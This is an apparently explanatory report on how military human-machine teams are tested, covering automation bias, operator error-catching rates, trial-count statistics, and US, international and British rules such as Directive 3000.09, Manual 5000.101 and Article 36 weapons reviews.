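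The paper's result on under-reliance is harder to believe. Cadets and civilians rejected correct AI advice at almost identical rates, 44.4% and 45.1% of trials, and Kahn and colleagues infer that whatever protects cadets from bad advice doesn't make them more open to good advice. But those percentages are shares of all trials, including those with wrong advice. The cadets' 44.4% is 229 trials out of 516, of which only about 258 would have had correct advice. Taken literally, these figures mean that cadets rejected good advice almost nine times in ten. The 516 trials are also about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the AI and the cadet agreed. The count of rejections probably includes cadets who already had the right answer and kept it. If so, the experiment doesn't show how often future officers reject good advice.

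The experimenters also told participants either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that it was still being tested. Cadets switched nearly twice as often with the supposedly well-tested adviser, while civilians of the same age barely distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust, and it would be sensible outside the laboratory. But in the experiment the advice was equally likely to be right under either description, so the label changed the cadets' behaviour without helping them judge the advice. Announcing that a machine has passed its tests could have the same effect on a real crew, who would then use it differently from the crews in the tests.

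Better machines may also make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If that holds for military systems, d falls as a rises, and part of each improvement in the machine is lost when a person uses it.

### Whether explanations help

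Evidence is mixed on whether teams do better when the machine gives its reasons, which are meant to help the operator tell good advice from bad. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly affected team performance, and they suggested that researchers spend less effort on both. In the 2026 data, they found larger gains over people working alone when the AI explained itself.

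Generative AI may give better explanations because it can answer in ordinary language. But the 2026 finding is exploratory, and experiments with explanations may differ from the others in the task, the participants or the AI. The finding also concerns the gain over unaided people, which can grow because people accept more of a strong AI's advice, even if they have not become better at spotting its mistakes.

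In the formula, an explanation is useful if it raises c without lowering d, or raises d without lowering c. A fluent justification for a wrong answer could easily lower d. Kahn and colleagues report, from other research, that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can encourage misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The designs that reduced automation bias most made users check the output themselves. So a test of an explanation feature should include plenty of cases where the machine gives an explanation for a wrong answer. If the machine is 97% accurate, a random sample of 100 cases would contain only about three.

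Explanations also take time to read. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, imagine an AI that recommends a landing order to an air traffic controller when an aircraft needs to land unexpectedly. If the controller can't understand the recommendation quickly enough, or if it keeps changing, she may start ignoring the AI altogether or follow it without understanding it. This can happen even if the AI's landing orders are good.

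### Attention, handovers and updates

Even an operator with excellent judgement needs time to use it. The review of team metrics by Damacharla and colleagues includes "robot attention demand", the fraction of task time that a person spends interacting with one robot. Its inverse, "fan-out", is the number of similar robots that one person can handle. If each drone takes 20% of the operator's time, the fan-out is five.

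That is fine until something goes wrong. Suppose two of the five drones run into trouble at the same time and each needs 60% of the operator's attention. The other three still need 20% each, so the total is 180% and some of the work has to wait. Testers would never see this in trials with one drone at a time, however many they ran.

A busy operator can also lose situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The Department of Defense warns that an operator's mental workload can change dramatically when separate systems are combined, and that displays designed around the machine's data needs can overwhelm a person at a critical moment. The machine usually hands over control when the operator has lost track of events and is poorly placed to take over.

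One American flight-test team examined handovers before flying an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. After the aircraft had been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes, the team used system-theoretic process analysis, in which experts map who controls what and work out how each command could become dangerous. The Department of Defense reports that the team found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the test procedures. In some cases it was unclear whether the human or the autonomy should be in control. Even the manoeuvre meant to make the switch to human control safe might have been unsafe. The method's results depend heavily on who does the analysis, and it gives no probabilities, but it costs far less than finding the same problems in flight.

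An update can make a machine more accurate but the team less accurate, because operators learn a machine's weaknesses and adjust to them. Motley's 90% accurate machine gets every foggy case wrong and every other case right. An experienced operator trusts it in clear weather and ignores it in fog, where her own judgement is right 80% of the time. Together they are right in 90% + 8% = 98% of cases. If engineers retrain the machine to be right 95% of the time in any weather and the operator carries on as before, the team's accuracy falls to 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 80% = 93.5%.

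Telling her to trust the new version everywhere would bring the team up to 95%, still short of 98%. Unlike the old machine's errors, the new one's are not easy to predict. The numbers are invented, but they show how a machine can pass all its old tests again with higher scores and still make the team worse. This could happen without an update if a machine keeps learning in service.

### Why people make testing expensive

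Suppose ten crews each run 20 engagements with a new system, 200 in all. A sharp crew will tend to do well in most of its 20 and a weak crew badly, so engagements by the same crew are not independent. Statisticians describe the resemblance with a within-crew correlation, ρ. It is 0 if results from the same crew are no more alike than results from different crews, and 1 if each crew always gets the same result. The design effect measures how much information the resemblance costs. For m engagements per crew:

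design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. The 200 engagements therefore provide as much information about the average crew as 200 divided by 4.8, or about 42, independent engagements.

If all 200 succeeded and were independent, the zero-failure rule would give 95% confidence in a success rate of at least 98.5%. With 42, the minimum success rate at the same confidence would be roughly 93%.

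More engagements with the same crews barely help. Using more crews does:

| Crews | Engagements per crew | Total engagements | Equivalent independent trials (ρ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 42 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 48 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 71 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 111 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 |

However many engagements they completed, ten crews could never provide the equivalent of more than 50 independent trials. At 20 engagements per crew, testers would need 72 crews to match the 299 independent trials needed to show a 99% success rate. Helmer and colleagues say that, for most systems, testers might at best get tens of participants.

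The value of 0.2 for ρ is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. If ρ is 0.05, the original 200 engagements are equivalent to 103 independent ones, and if it is 0.4, they are equivalent to 23. Ten crews are too few to estimate ρ well, and if none of them ever fails, the results contain no information about it.

The problem is smaller when testers compare two versions of a machine. Each crew can try both in random order, so differences between crews largely cancel out. This is a good way to find out whether a new display helps, but it doesn't give a success rate for the whole force.

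Engineers can test every new model on the same stored images, but a crew that has already fought a scenario remembers where the ambush is, so testers need either a new scenario or a new crew. Crews also improve with practice, so testers can't treat the twentieth engagement as a repeat of the first.

### The crew is part of what is tested

Since c and d are properties of the operator, a test result applies only to people like those who took part. The West Point comparison suggests how much this could matter. With the same aircraft and the same supposed AI, bad advice misled civilians more than twice as often as cadets. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people recruited through online work platforms tended to gain less from AI than other participants did.

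An armed force could therefore run a test correctly and still get a misleading result. It might test the system with experienced test pilots and then give it to new graduates, or train its test crews for two weeks when ordinary units will get two days. Ten crews from one squadron, all taught by the same instructor, may also resemble each other more than ten crews from across the force. Boardman, of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in the paper with Helmer and colleagues that testing has to cover users' training, their understanding of the system and their ability to step in when needed.

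An operating envelope for a team should specify the crew as well as the weather. For example, the test evidence might cover only crews who have at least 40 hours on the current software version and supervise no more than three drones. If a unit later cuts training below 40 hours, it is operating outside the envelope, even though the machine is the same one that passed its tests.

### What testers measure

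The obvious measure is the outcome, such as how many targets the team identified correctly and how closely the result matched the commander's intent. Testers also time responses, because a correct decision may come too late. The Department of Defense cautions that accuracy and reaction time may miss much of what people contribute to a complicated operation, so it also wants evidence about situation awareness, communication and whether everyone knows who is responsible for what.

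Workload is harder to observe. Testers can ask operators after the mission how busy they felt, but the answers depend on memory. Damacharla and colleagues list physical measures, including eye tracking to show where attention goes, heartbeat analysis, and tests for stress hormones in blood, saliva or urine. But an operator's heart could be racing because the display is confusing, which is a design fault, or just because the mission is frightening.

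Trust calibration is even harder to measure. A common approach puts trust and performance on the same scale and treats the gap between them as the error. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) applied it to simulated operators. The error was 8.9 points when the operators were very busy and the robot was steady, and 33.2 points when the robot was unreliable, because the operators' trust stayed high despite its failures. Since the operators were simulated, these figures illustrate the measure but are weak evidence about soldiers.

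Even a perfect score on this measure can be misleading. Suppose an operator must choose between "friend" and "enemy", and her trust in a 70% accurate machine is exactly 70%. If she follows its advice in a random 70% of cases and chooses the opposite in the rest, the team is right in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases. If she always followed it, the team would be right in 70%. Testers learn more by measuring c and d directly, which means planting known errors and counting how many she catches and how many good recommendations she rejects.

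In its 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense describes models and measures of human-autonomy teaming as "not yet comprehensive or mature" for its purposes. Current metrics rely on single-use test cases that don't treat people and machines as partners or show how to measure the team's effectiveness. The recommended methods assume that people respond predictably and that the machine behaves stably, but the department acknowledges that both assumptions may fail under stress. Checking that a measure of trust or awareness captures what it is supposed to takes specialist staff and a lot of money.

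The guidebook also leaves out decision aids that do not physically act, so its advice on measuring teams isn't written for software like Maven.

### Counting the person as part of the system

Helmer and colleagues propose redefining the "system" in a test to include the algorithm, the vehicle or other platform, and the people whose actions affect the result. Their best argument is that many designs already depend on a person to correct the machine's errors, but testers generally don't check whether people do this. Testers also tend to overlook the chance that a person will overrule the machine when it is right. If a safety case relies on an operator to catch the machine's mistakes, the rate at which she catches them needs evidence like any other performance figure.

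The paper summarises a conference session and contains no new data, but the experiments support its main claim. Testing the team is difficult because AI needs many test cases and each person can only do a few. Helmer and colleagues know of no demonstrated way around this. Tests with people also traditionally come late in development, though they can start earlier. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) recommends trying out displays and transfers of control with real operators on early prototypes. But those operators are working with an unfinished machine, so the results help designers more than the people who have to approve the final version.

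Contracts are also a problem, because a company can promise that its vision software will be 95% accurate but has no control over how the army selects and trains the people who use it. If the team fails, the company can blame the crew and the army can blame the software. Separate tests of the machine are still needed because they settle such disputes and are cheap enough to repeat after every change. Counting the person as part of the system therefore makes testing more expensive, since it replaces very little of the existing testing.

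Testing with simulated people would be much cheaper. In *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) propose using simulation to compare ways of dividing the work. In their example, a drone scans the roads through a minefield, a human or an AI judges whether each road is clear, and an uncrewed ground vehicle drives down the chosen one. The AI is fast, but its accuracy varies a lot with the terrain, while the human is slower and more consistent. In one arrangement the human approves the AI's judgements, in another the AI can overrule the human, and in a third they divide the roads by terrain.

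Changing only the arrangement of the team, with the same AI and the same human skill, significantly changed the results. Some teams performed outside the range between the human alone and the AI alone, so testers could not have predicted their performance by testing each separately. Enlarging the map while keeping the same density of mines also changed how some arrangements compared with the others.

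However, the simulated humans in this minefield are a few rules in a program. The one who approves the AI's judgements, for example, trusts it a little more after each correct call and 20% less after hitting a mine. Real operators may not behave this way, and Helmer and colleagues say that nobody yet has a validated way to simulate such teams. The simulation is better suited to choosing what to test. If it shows that two of nine arrangements are fragile, testers can use their few available crews on those two.

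## What do United States rules require before deployment?

The Pentagon's rules require a great deal of testing but don't set an amount. They specify which kinds of test a programme must hold, who must see the results and which weapons need approval from the department's top officials, but not a required success rate, confidence level or number of crews.

Everyone in the Department of Defense must follow its directives and manuals, but guidebooks and frameworks are only advisory. For human-machine teams, the main binding documents are a 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons and a 2024 manual on operational testing of systems that use AI.

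### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires "rigorous" verification and validation and "realistic" developmental and operational testing for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets that an operator has selected.

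The directive aims for "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts, and that it will finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended or, if it can't, stop or ask the operator. The weapon must also be robust enough to minimise failures. The directive attaches no percentage to "confidence", so the word has its everyday meaning. The glossary defines "minimise" as reducing the chance and consequences of unintended attacks "to acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, but the directive doesn't define an acceptable level. Two wingmen could therefore both comply, one after 59 engagements without a mistake and the other after 299, if the officials who read the results were satisfied.

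The directive comes closest to a sufficiency standard in a check before formal development of certain autonomous weapons. Senior officials must verify that test plans exist to establish reliability and effectiveness "to a sufficient standard", in keeping with the harm that an unintended attack could do. Tying the amount of testing to the possible harm is sensible, but this check covers only the plans. Before fielding, the officials verify that testers have assessed performance under realistic conditions. Read literally, the directive requires this assessment but does not specify what result the weapon must achieve.

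The programme must also have demonstrated by then that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct bad behaviour, and that the interface, doctrine and training allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The second requirement applies to the whole team, but again the rules specify no measure for it.

The directive assigns the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering to oversee "the establishment of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. Neither the directive nor the testing manual that followed almost two years later contains such thresholds. The Under Secretary also oversees the writing of "concrete, testable requirements" for all the non-AI parts of these weapons. For the AI, the Under Secretary and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) share the equivalent task of writing testable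 requirements for the department's ethical principles and its strategy for responsible AI. Reliability is one of those principles, but its text only commits the department to test AI within "explicit, well-defined uses".

The Department of Defense counts human error and faulty human-machine interaction among the causes of a weapon's failure. So if operators misread the display and attack the wrong vehicle, the weapon system has failed, even if the machine worked as its engineers intended. Helmer and colleagues also argue for treating the crew as part of the system. The armed services must also certify that operators have had suitable training.

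The rules for updates are stricter about safety than about performance. After initial operational testing, testers must check that each change has left critical safety features intact, using automated tools where they can. DOT&E can order "appropriate and tailored" tests of any new operating state, and larger changes may require another operational test of the whole system. An update that preserved the safety features could pass the mandatory check even if it made operators worse at judging when to trust the machine.

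### Which weapons need senior approval

Besides testing, a new autonomous weapon needs approval from three officials before formal development and again before fielding, unless it is exempt. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the research under secretary for the first approval and the acquisition under secretary for the second. The Deputy Secretary can waive the review in urgent cases.

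The exemptions depend on what the weapon attacks and how much the operator decides. Here is how the directive would probably apply to five imaginary systems:

| System | Directive's testing rules | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Wingman that attacks only the aircraft its pilot has picked | Apply | Not needed |
| Wingman that searches an area and attacks any tank of a given model | Apply | Needed |
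| Gun that shoots down drones attacking a crewed base, with an operator who can stop it | Apply | Not needed |
| Unarmed scout drone that flies itself | Don't apply | Not needed |
| Separate software that recommends targets to an analyst | Probably don't apply | Not needed |

The two wingmen could be the same aircraft with different software settings. An operator who picks a particular formation of enemy tanks has selected a "specific target group", so the weapon is semi-autonomous. Picking only a model of tank doesn't make it semi-autonomous, because the machine then selects which tanks to attack. A weapon with both modes needs the review, even if its crews would nearly always use the semi-autonomous one.

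An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or the enemy's likely countermeasures change so much that they fall outside the earlier approval. The officials have to judge whether a change is that large. Retraining a vision model might qualify, but the directive gives no measure, such as the share of test pictures on which the old and new models disagree.

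The gun is exempt from senior review because it attacks equipment, defends against a sudden or massed attack, and has an operator who can intervene. Many counter-drone weapons should fit that description. The exemption doesn't remove the duty to test, so a counter-drone gun still has to go through realistic operational trials.

The testing rules probably don't apply to the analyst's software because the directive doesn't cover autonomous systems that are not weapons. This is less certain if the software is built into a weapon, because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes one that uses autonomy to identify targets, rank them or point them out to an operator. A program that ranks targets inside a drone's control station would therefore fall under the directive, but the same program on an analyst's computer might not.

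The directive also excludes cyber weapons and mines. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the directive doesn't bind the Central Intelligence Agency, although the CIA has played an active role in armed drone operations. The organisation wanted the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and limit its use of waivers.

The 2023 text replaced one from 2012. Breaking Defense reported that the directive had grown from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to guide programmes through the process, but that it imposed no major new limits on development. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed January 2023 as the directive's latest update.

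The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Secretary until 3 September to update the 2023 text and ordered a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline, and the 2023 text is still the latest known to be public. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, interpreted the memorandum as part of a more cautious turn by the Trump administration, though it was also meant to speed up the adoption of AI. Congress may add more rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate committee had approved some, which is only an early step towards a law.

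### The dispute over what an autonomous weapon is

The order to update the directive started an argument about its main definition, that of an autonomous weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argues that the definition should include any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it runs inside a munition or commands one. The paper says people wrongly picture an autonomous weapon as a drone or a missile. Software that commands drones can combine sensor data, assign targets and decide when to strike, and it may soon do so without a human operator.

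Bondar and Mande point out that the existing definition is already based on function. A system that selects targets and orders strikes by itself seems to meet it, whatever it is made of. They want the directive to name such software explicitly, so that nobody can argue that only the drone meets the definition.

But they also describe their proposal more broadly, as bringing any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction" within the directive. This wording would cover some human-machine teams that the narrower wording leaves out. For example, if Maven recommends a target and an analyst has to approve it, Maven doesn't select and engage the target without human intervention, but its recommendation can lead to a kill.

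Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends tightening the existing terms to reflect current technology, without rebuilding the directive. People often use "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised", "lethal autonomous" and the newer "agentic warfare" interchangeably, which can lead to dangerous oversights when forces deploy the weapons.

The more conservative position is easier to put into practice. CSIS praises Ukraine's Delta battlefield software for adding applications one at a time as soldiers needed them. If similar American software counted as an autonomous weapon, every substantial change to its algorithms could require new approval from three of the department's most senior officials. Bondar and Mande want the United States to experiment faster, but they don't explain how such frequent changes would fit with the review.

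A new label would subject recommendation software to the directive's duty to test and possibly to a senior review, but the directive would still not specify how often analysts must catch the software's mistakes. The testing manual may matter more for these systems because it already covers many of them.

### Manual 5000.101

In December 2024, DOT&E issued Department of Defense Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation*. It applies to systems that run at least partly on AI and that the Pentagon acquires, whether by the usual routes or special ones. The manual therefore covers an AI program that recommends targets, even if the directive doesn't.

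Much of the manual concerns data. Developers train a model on one set of examples, tune it on another, and share a third with the testers to see what the finished model can do. The testers also need an independent test dataset that shares no examples with the others and that the developers never see. It has to represent real operations, allow for faulty inputs, and include unfamiliar examples as well as ones like the training data.

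The secrecy matters because developers can do well on a shared test by luck. Suppose a company builds 20 versions of a vision model. Each is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the company tests them all on the same 100 pictures and keeps the best, that version will probably score 95% or more. On new pictures, it will score about 90%.

The manual does not specify a size for the independent dataset. The set should grow over time and cover the space of possible operations "with statistical significance", but that phrase has no definite meaning until someone states what difference the test must detect and with what risk of error. Until then, 300 pictures or 300,000 could comply. Keeping the dataset secret also loses some of its benefit if testers report detailed failures after every update, because developers can use the reports to tune the next version.

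Tests on stored pictures evaluate only the machine, so the manual separately requires testers to evaluate the human-machine team. The test strategy must include a plan for this. Testers must find out how well users can predict and interpret the system's behaviour, including outside the conditions it was expected to handle. They also examine whether users notice unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm to the mission. The manual recommends taking physiological and cognitive measurements of operators and supplementing live trials with simulation.

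This list covers much of what a test of the machine misses. One item, a user's ability to notice and prevent bad outcomes, is close to d, the probability that an operator catches a wrong recommendation. No item matches c, the probability that the operator accepts a right one, as closely. Testers must evaluate "the existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system", but that confidence may be unwarranted. There is also no minimum number of crews, so a test with three crews from the same squadron could meet the requirement to evaluate teaming.

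The manual comes closest to a standard for how much testing is enough when it tells the services' operational test agencies to "define OT&E adequacy criteria", where OT&E means operational test and evaluation. It gives two examples. An agency could measure how much the test data differ from the training data, because testing a model only on near copies of its training pictures is a weak test. Or it could check whether combinations of features found in real operations, such as fog at night, also occur in the test data. Neither example includes a pass mark. Each agency must write its own criteria, and two agencies could write very different ones for the same drone.

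Testers use a "risk-based level of test" to decide how much effort a system deserves. They assess what could go wrong, how likely it is and how it would affect the mission or the users, then use that assessment to help set the scope of the tests. For example, they might require a program that sorts maintenance records to show only a 90% success rate with 90% confidence, but require 99% with 95% confidence for one that identifies targets. By the zero-failure rule, the first program would need 22 trials and the second would need 299.

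Those figures are only an illustration, because the manual has no scale for converting a level of risk into a number of trials. The assessment also requires an estimate of how likely the system is to fail, which the tests are partly meant to measure. Early on, testers have to rely on judgement and revise it as results come in. If their first estimate is too optimistic, they may plan too few trials to reveal the error.

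### Generative AI, commercial models and urgent purchases

The manual doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI or "other advanced types of AI". In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error from rewards. Generative AI produces new material, such as text, pictures or plans. DOT&E intended to update the manual when test procedures for these technologies matured, but gave no date. It is unclear whether DOT&E has since lifted the exclusion. The 2026 review by Richard and colleagues suggests that test procedures for agentic systems were still immature.

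The exclusion leaves out some of the systems that most need guidance. The Agent Network launched in June 2026 would fall outside the 2024 manual if its agents run on generative models, as such agents usually do. The manual's rules on independent data and teaming also would not apply to a wingman that learned its combat manoeuvres through reinforcement learning, though the directive would still require rigorous testing. General rules for operational testing also remain in force, so the exclusion doesn't allow a programme to skip testing altogether. The manual still tells planners to account for "hallucinations", even though that problem is mostly associated with generative AI, which the manual excludes.

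Commercial models are subject to the same rules as those built in government laboratories, but the rules can be hard to carry out. The manual calls for testers to have access to a model's training data and technical details. If a company keeps its vision model's training data secret, testers can't confirm that their independent pictures weren't used in training. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports an Air Force complaint, made in response to a government survey, that partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about data, algorithms or other characteristics.

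An urgent programme still has to test its system, because the directive applies to every acquisition route and counts putting a prototype into operational use as fielding. Tests, exercises and experiments don't count as fielding, which seems reasonable, since a unit has to try a weapon before anyone can approve it. However, the difference between an experiment and fielding could become unclear if a unit takes an experimental system to a combat zone and keeps using it.

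Small programmes may get less outside scrutiny. Under the directive, DOT&E approves operational test plans for major programmes and for others it has chosen to oversee. A cheap drone that falls in neither group still needs testing, but the service that wants to buy it can approve the plan.

Pressure to move faster is strongest for counter-drone weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported on a November memo meant to reform the Pentagon's long process for approving their purchase and fielding. The rules set no minimum amount of testing, so a programme can save time by running fewer trials, although part of the delay may be paperwork that could be cut without reducing testing.

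### What the guidebooks and frameworks add

The two developmental-testing guidebooks of 2025 explain methods such as designed experiments and formal proof in much more detail than the binding rules do. The autonomy guidebook estimates that there are billions to trillions of combinations, but a programme can't use that estimate to choose which few hundred to test. That guidebook doesn't cover decision aids, so a team testing software like Maven has to rely on the guidebook for AI-enabled systems.

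The CDAO's testing frameworks are also guidance. Under Manual 5000.101, the CDAO issues "guidance, methodologies, and best practices" for testing AI and works with the other testing offices on shared tools. The manual also refers testers to the CDAO's Responsible AI toolkit for details on how to evaluate a system against the department's ethical principles. A programme can use these documents to identify which qualities to examine, but it still has to decide how much evidence about each is enough.

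Guidance can change faster than a directive, which helps when technology is changing quickly, but it is also easier to ignore. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has examined how closely programmes follow some of this guidance.

### GAO's survey of ten projects

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, covers Responsible AI, the Pentagon's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The Pentagon began with ethical principles in 2020, added six tenets in a 2021 memo, and divided the work into 64 lines of effort in a 2022 plan. In NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, said the department has signalled that the tenets should be followed, but that a memo is not a department instruction.

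GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Bot Mutiny lists them as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defence agencies. The projects, some at an early stage, included automatic target recognition, surveillance processing, agentic AI and tools for tactical decisions. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that GAO received the answers between June and August 2025. That was before the January 2026 strategy to speed up military AI, so the answers can't show its effect.

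Most respondents had at least begun to follow the tenets. Nine of the ten organisations had set up, or begun to set up, oversight bodies in their guidance, and seven had done the same for oversight activities. But four respondents told GAO that their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. Testers usually judge a system against its requirements, so if none of them covers operators' ability to spot the machine's errors, a programme can meet them all without measuring whether operators do so.

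Seven respondents expected someone to continuously monitor their system after deployment, and three didn't know whether anyone would. Both the directive and the manual rely on monitoring to show when a system needs more tests. If nobody monitors a system, it could operate outside its tested operating envelope without anyone noticing.

Six respondents said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and four said theirs had not. The six teams may simply have looked harder for risks, though NPR presented their answers as a cause for concern. It would be more worrying if the other four had an AI system ready for combat and had identified no risks. Some projects were still at an early stage, so it's unclear from the answers which explanation is right.

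The survey is too small to show how common any of these problems are, and GAO warns against generalising from it. The department had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was probably higher. Even if GAO had drawn its ten at random, a result of four out of ten would give a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 74%. GAO also asked whether programmes followed guidance, not whether they had run enough trials. The survey therefore provides examples of weak oversight, but no estimate of how many American systems have had too little testing.

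GAO has more direct evidence about the people who support these programmes. The Responsible AI Working Council, where different parts of the department are supposed to share solutions, didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four organisations said that during the gap they had run into problems that collaboration would have helped with. The CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the rest while the office was being reorganised. In April, 29 of the 64 lines of effort were still incomplete. Bot Mutiny also reports that Marines couldn't use Responsible AI tools on classified systems, where much of the work on weapons presumably takes place.

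GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter setting out members' duties and how often they meet, and that it deal with the division's staffing needs. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI. The Pentagon agreed to the charter and staffing recommendations but had completed neither by 22 October. Completing them would give programmes more help in applying the guidance but would not specify how much test evidence they need.

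### Why the rules leave the amount open

There is a good argument against setting a universal number of trials. Running 299 trials might take an afternoon for software that works on stored pictures, but could use up the whole stock of an expensive missile. For a machine that chooses its own targets, 299 trials might be far too few. A programme's staff and testers know how their system works, what a failure would do and what the enemy is likely to try, so they can choose a number better than someone writing a rule for the entire department.

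Requiring a fixed number of successes could also encourage bad tests. A programme that needed 299 successes would have a reason to fly in clear weather with its best crews, and would then meet the standard without learning much. Testing the human-machine team with representative data and in unfamiliar conditions, as the manual emphasises, is more useful than running many easy trials.

This argument works against setting a single number for every system, but it is less convincing as a case for having no minimum for any system, especially since the directive itself calls for minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Those thresholds could differ between a scout's navigation software and a weapon that selects people as targets. Leaving the choice to experts also assumes that programmes have enough of them, and GAO found seven of ten posts vacant in the division meant to help. If experts choose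 a low figure, an outside reviewer can question their judgement but has no departmental minimum to compare the figure with.

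## What do other states and international law require?

Outside the United States, the most widely shared legal duty is the weapons review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances". Approval can be conditional. For example, government lawyers might clear an attack drone for use against warships at sea but not against vehicles in a town.

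More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, including Britain, Australia, China and Russia. The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan and Turkey have not, although Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI*, notes that American policy has long required legal reviews. But published counts put the number of states with a formal review procedure at only about twenty, though others may review weapons without announcing it. Each state reviews its own weapons and can keep the result secret, and no international body checks the reviews.

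The treaty does not specify how much testing is required, partly because it covers everything from rifle bullets to software. A few dozen shots into gelatine may be enough to show a lawyer what a bullet does to a body. The law that the reviewer applies prohibits weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific military target, or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires, but it sets no maximum error rate. A 2006 guide for reviewers from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the Geneva Conventions, includes failure rates among the evidence to consider but does not specify an acceptable rate.

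### Does a review need data on the operators?

Two armies that use the same targeting software may attack the wrong targets at very different rates, because one army's operators catch more of the software's errors. A lawyer reviewing the weapon could not see this difference from the software's test score alone. The usual argument that such a weapon is legal is that a person will stop its mistakes, so the lawyer needs to know how often operators actually catch them.

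Callahan gives a partial answer. He wants reviewers to stop debating whether AI can be trustworthy and look for proof that a specific system performs its task lawfully in a specific context. In his example, software watches a convoy of identical pickup trucks, of a kind that both civilians and irregular fighters drive. Testers would run the software through thousands of similarly ambiguous scenes until they had "an extremely high degree of confidence" in it, which he doesn't quantify. He works for Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing for AI, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. His method is also much better for testing the software than for testing its users, who can't sit through thousands of scenes.

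He accepts that no accuracy score can settle whether an attack is proportionate, meaning that the expected harm to civilians isn't excessive compared with the military gain. He would instead check whether an AI planner suggests less harmful options, such as a smaller bomb when a school is nearby. But these suggestions do little good if busy commanders always pick the first option on the screen.

People usually answer demands for more evidence by citing the Protocol's negotiators, who recorded that a state must examine a weapon's "normal or expected use" but need not foresee every misuse, since people can misuse almost any weapon. A reviewer who had to consider every possible crew in all possible conditions could never approve a weapon. The review also isn't the only legal safeguard, because commanders must still take precautions in each attack.

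This is a good reply to a demand for exhaustive testing. It is a weaker reply to a demand for some testing of users, because people normally trust a machine too readily when it is usually right, and an operator who does so isn't misusing it. It is harder to decide which operators are normal, since cadets and civilians of the same age respond so differently to the same bad advice. The reviewer could approve the weapon only for crews with the same training as the test crews. A state that buys the weapon abroad would then need new evidence, because the seller tested it with its own crews.

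### Britain, Australia, NATO and China

National rules could make up for what the treaty leaves out, by naming a threshold, an official who decides or a method for deciding.

Joint Service Publication 936, the British Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on "dependable" AI, requires organisations within defence to have a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who answers for how they apply the ministry's ethical principles. Projects must assess their ethical risks and keep verifying and validating a system throughout its life. Reliability is one of the principles, but it doesn't specify a required success rate. Military lawyers at the ministry's doctrine centre carry out the Article 36 reviews.

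British safety rules also require a project to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means until any further reduction would take grossly more money or effort than it was worth. In principle, testers could use this rule to decide when to stop testing. But it comes from health and safety law, which protects workers and the public, and it is hard to apply to the number of wrong targets an army may accept in a war.

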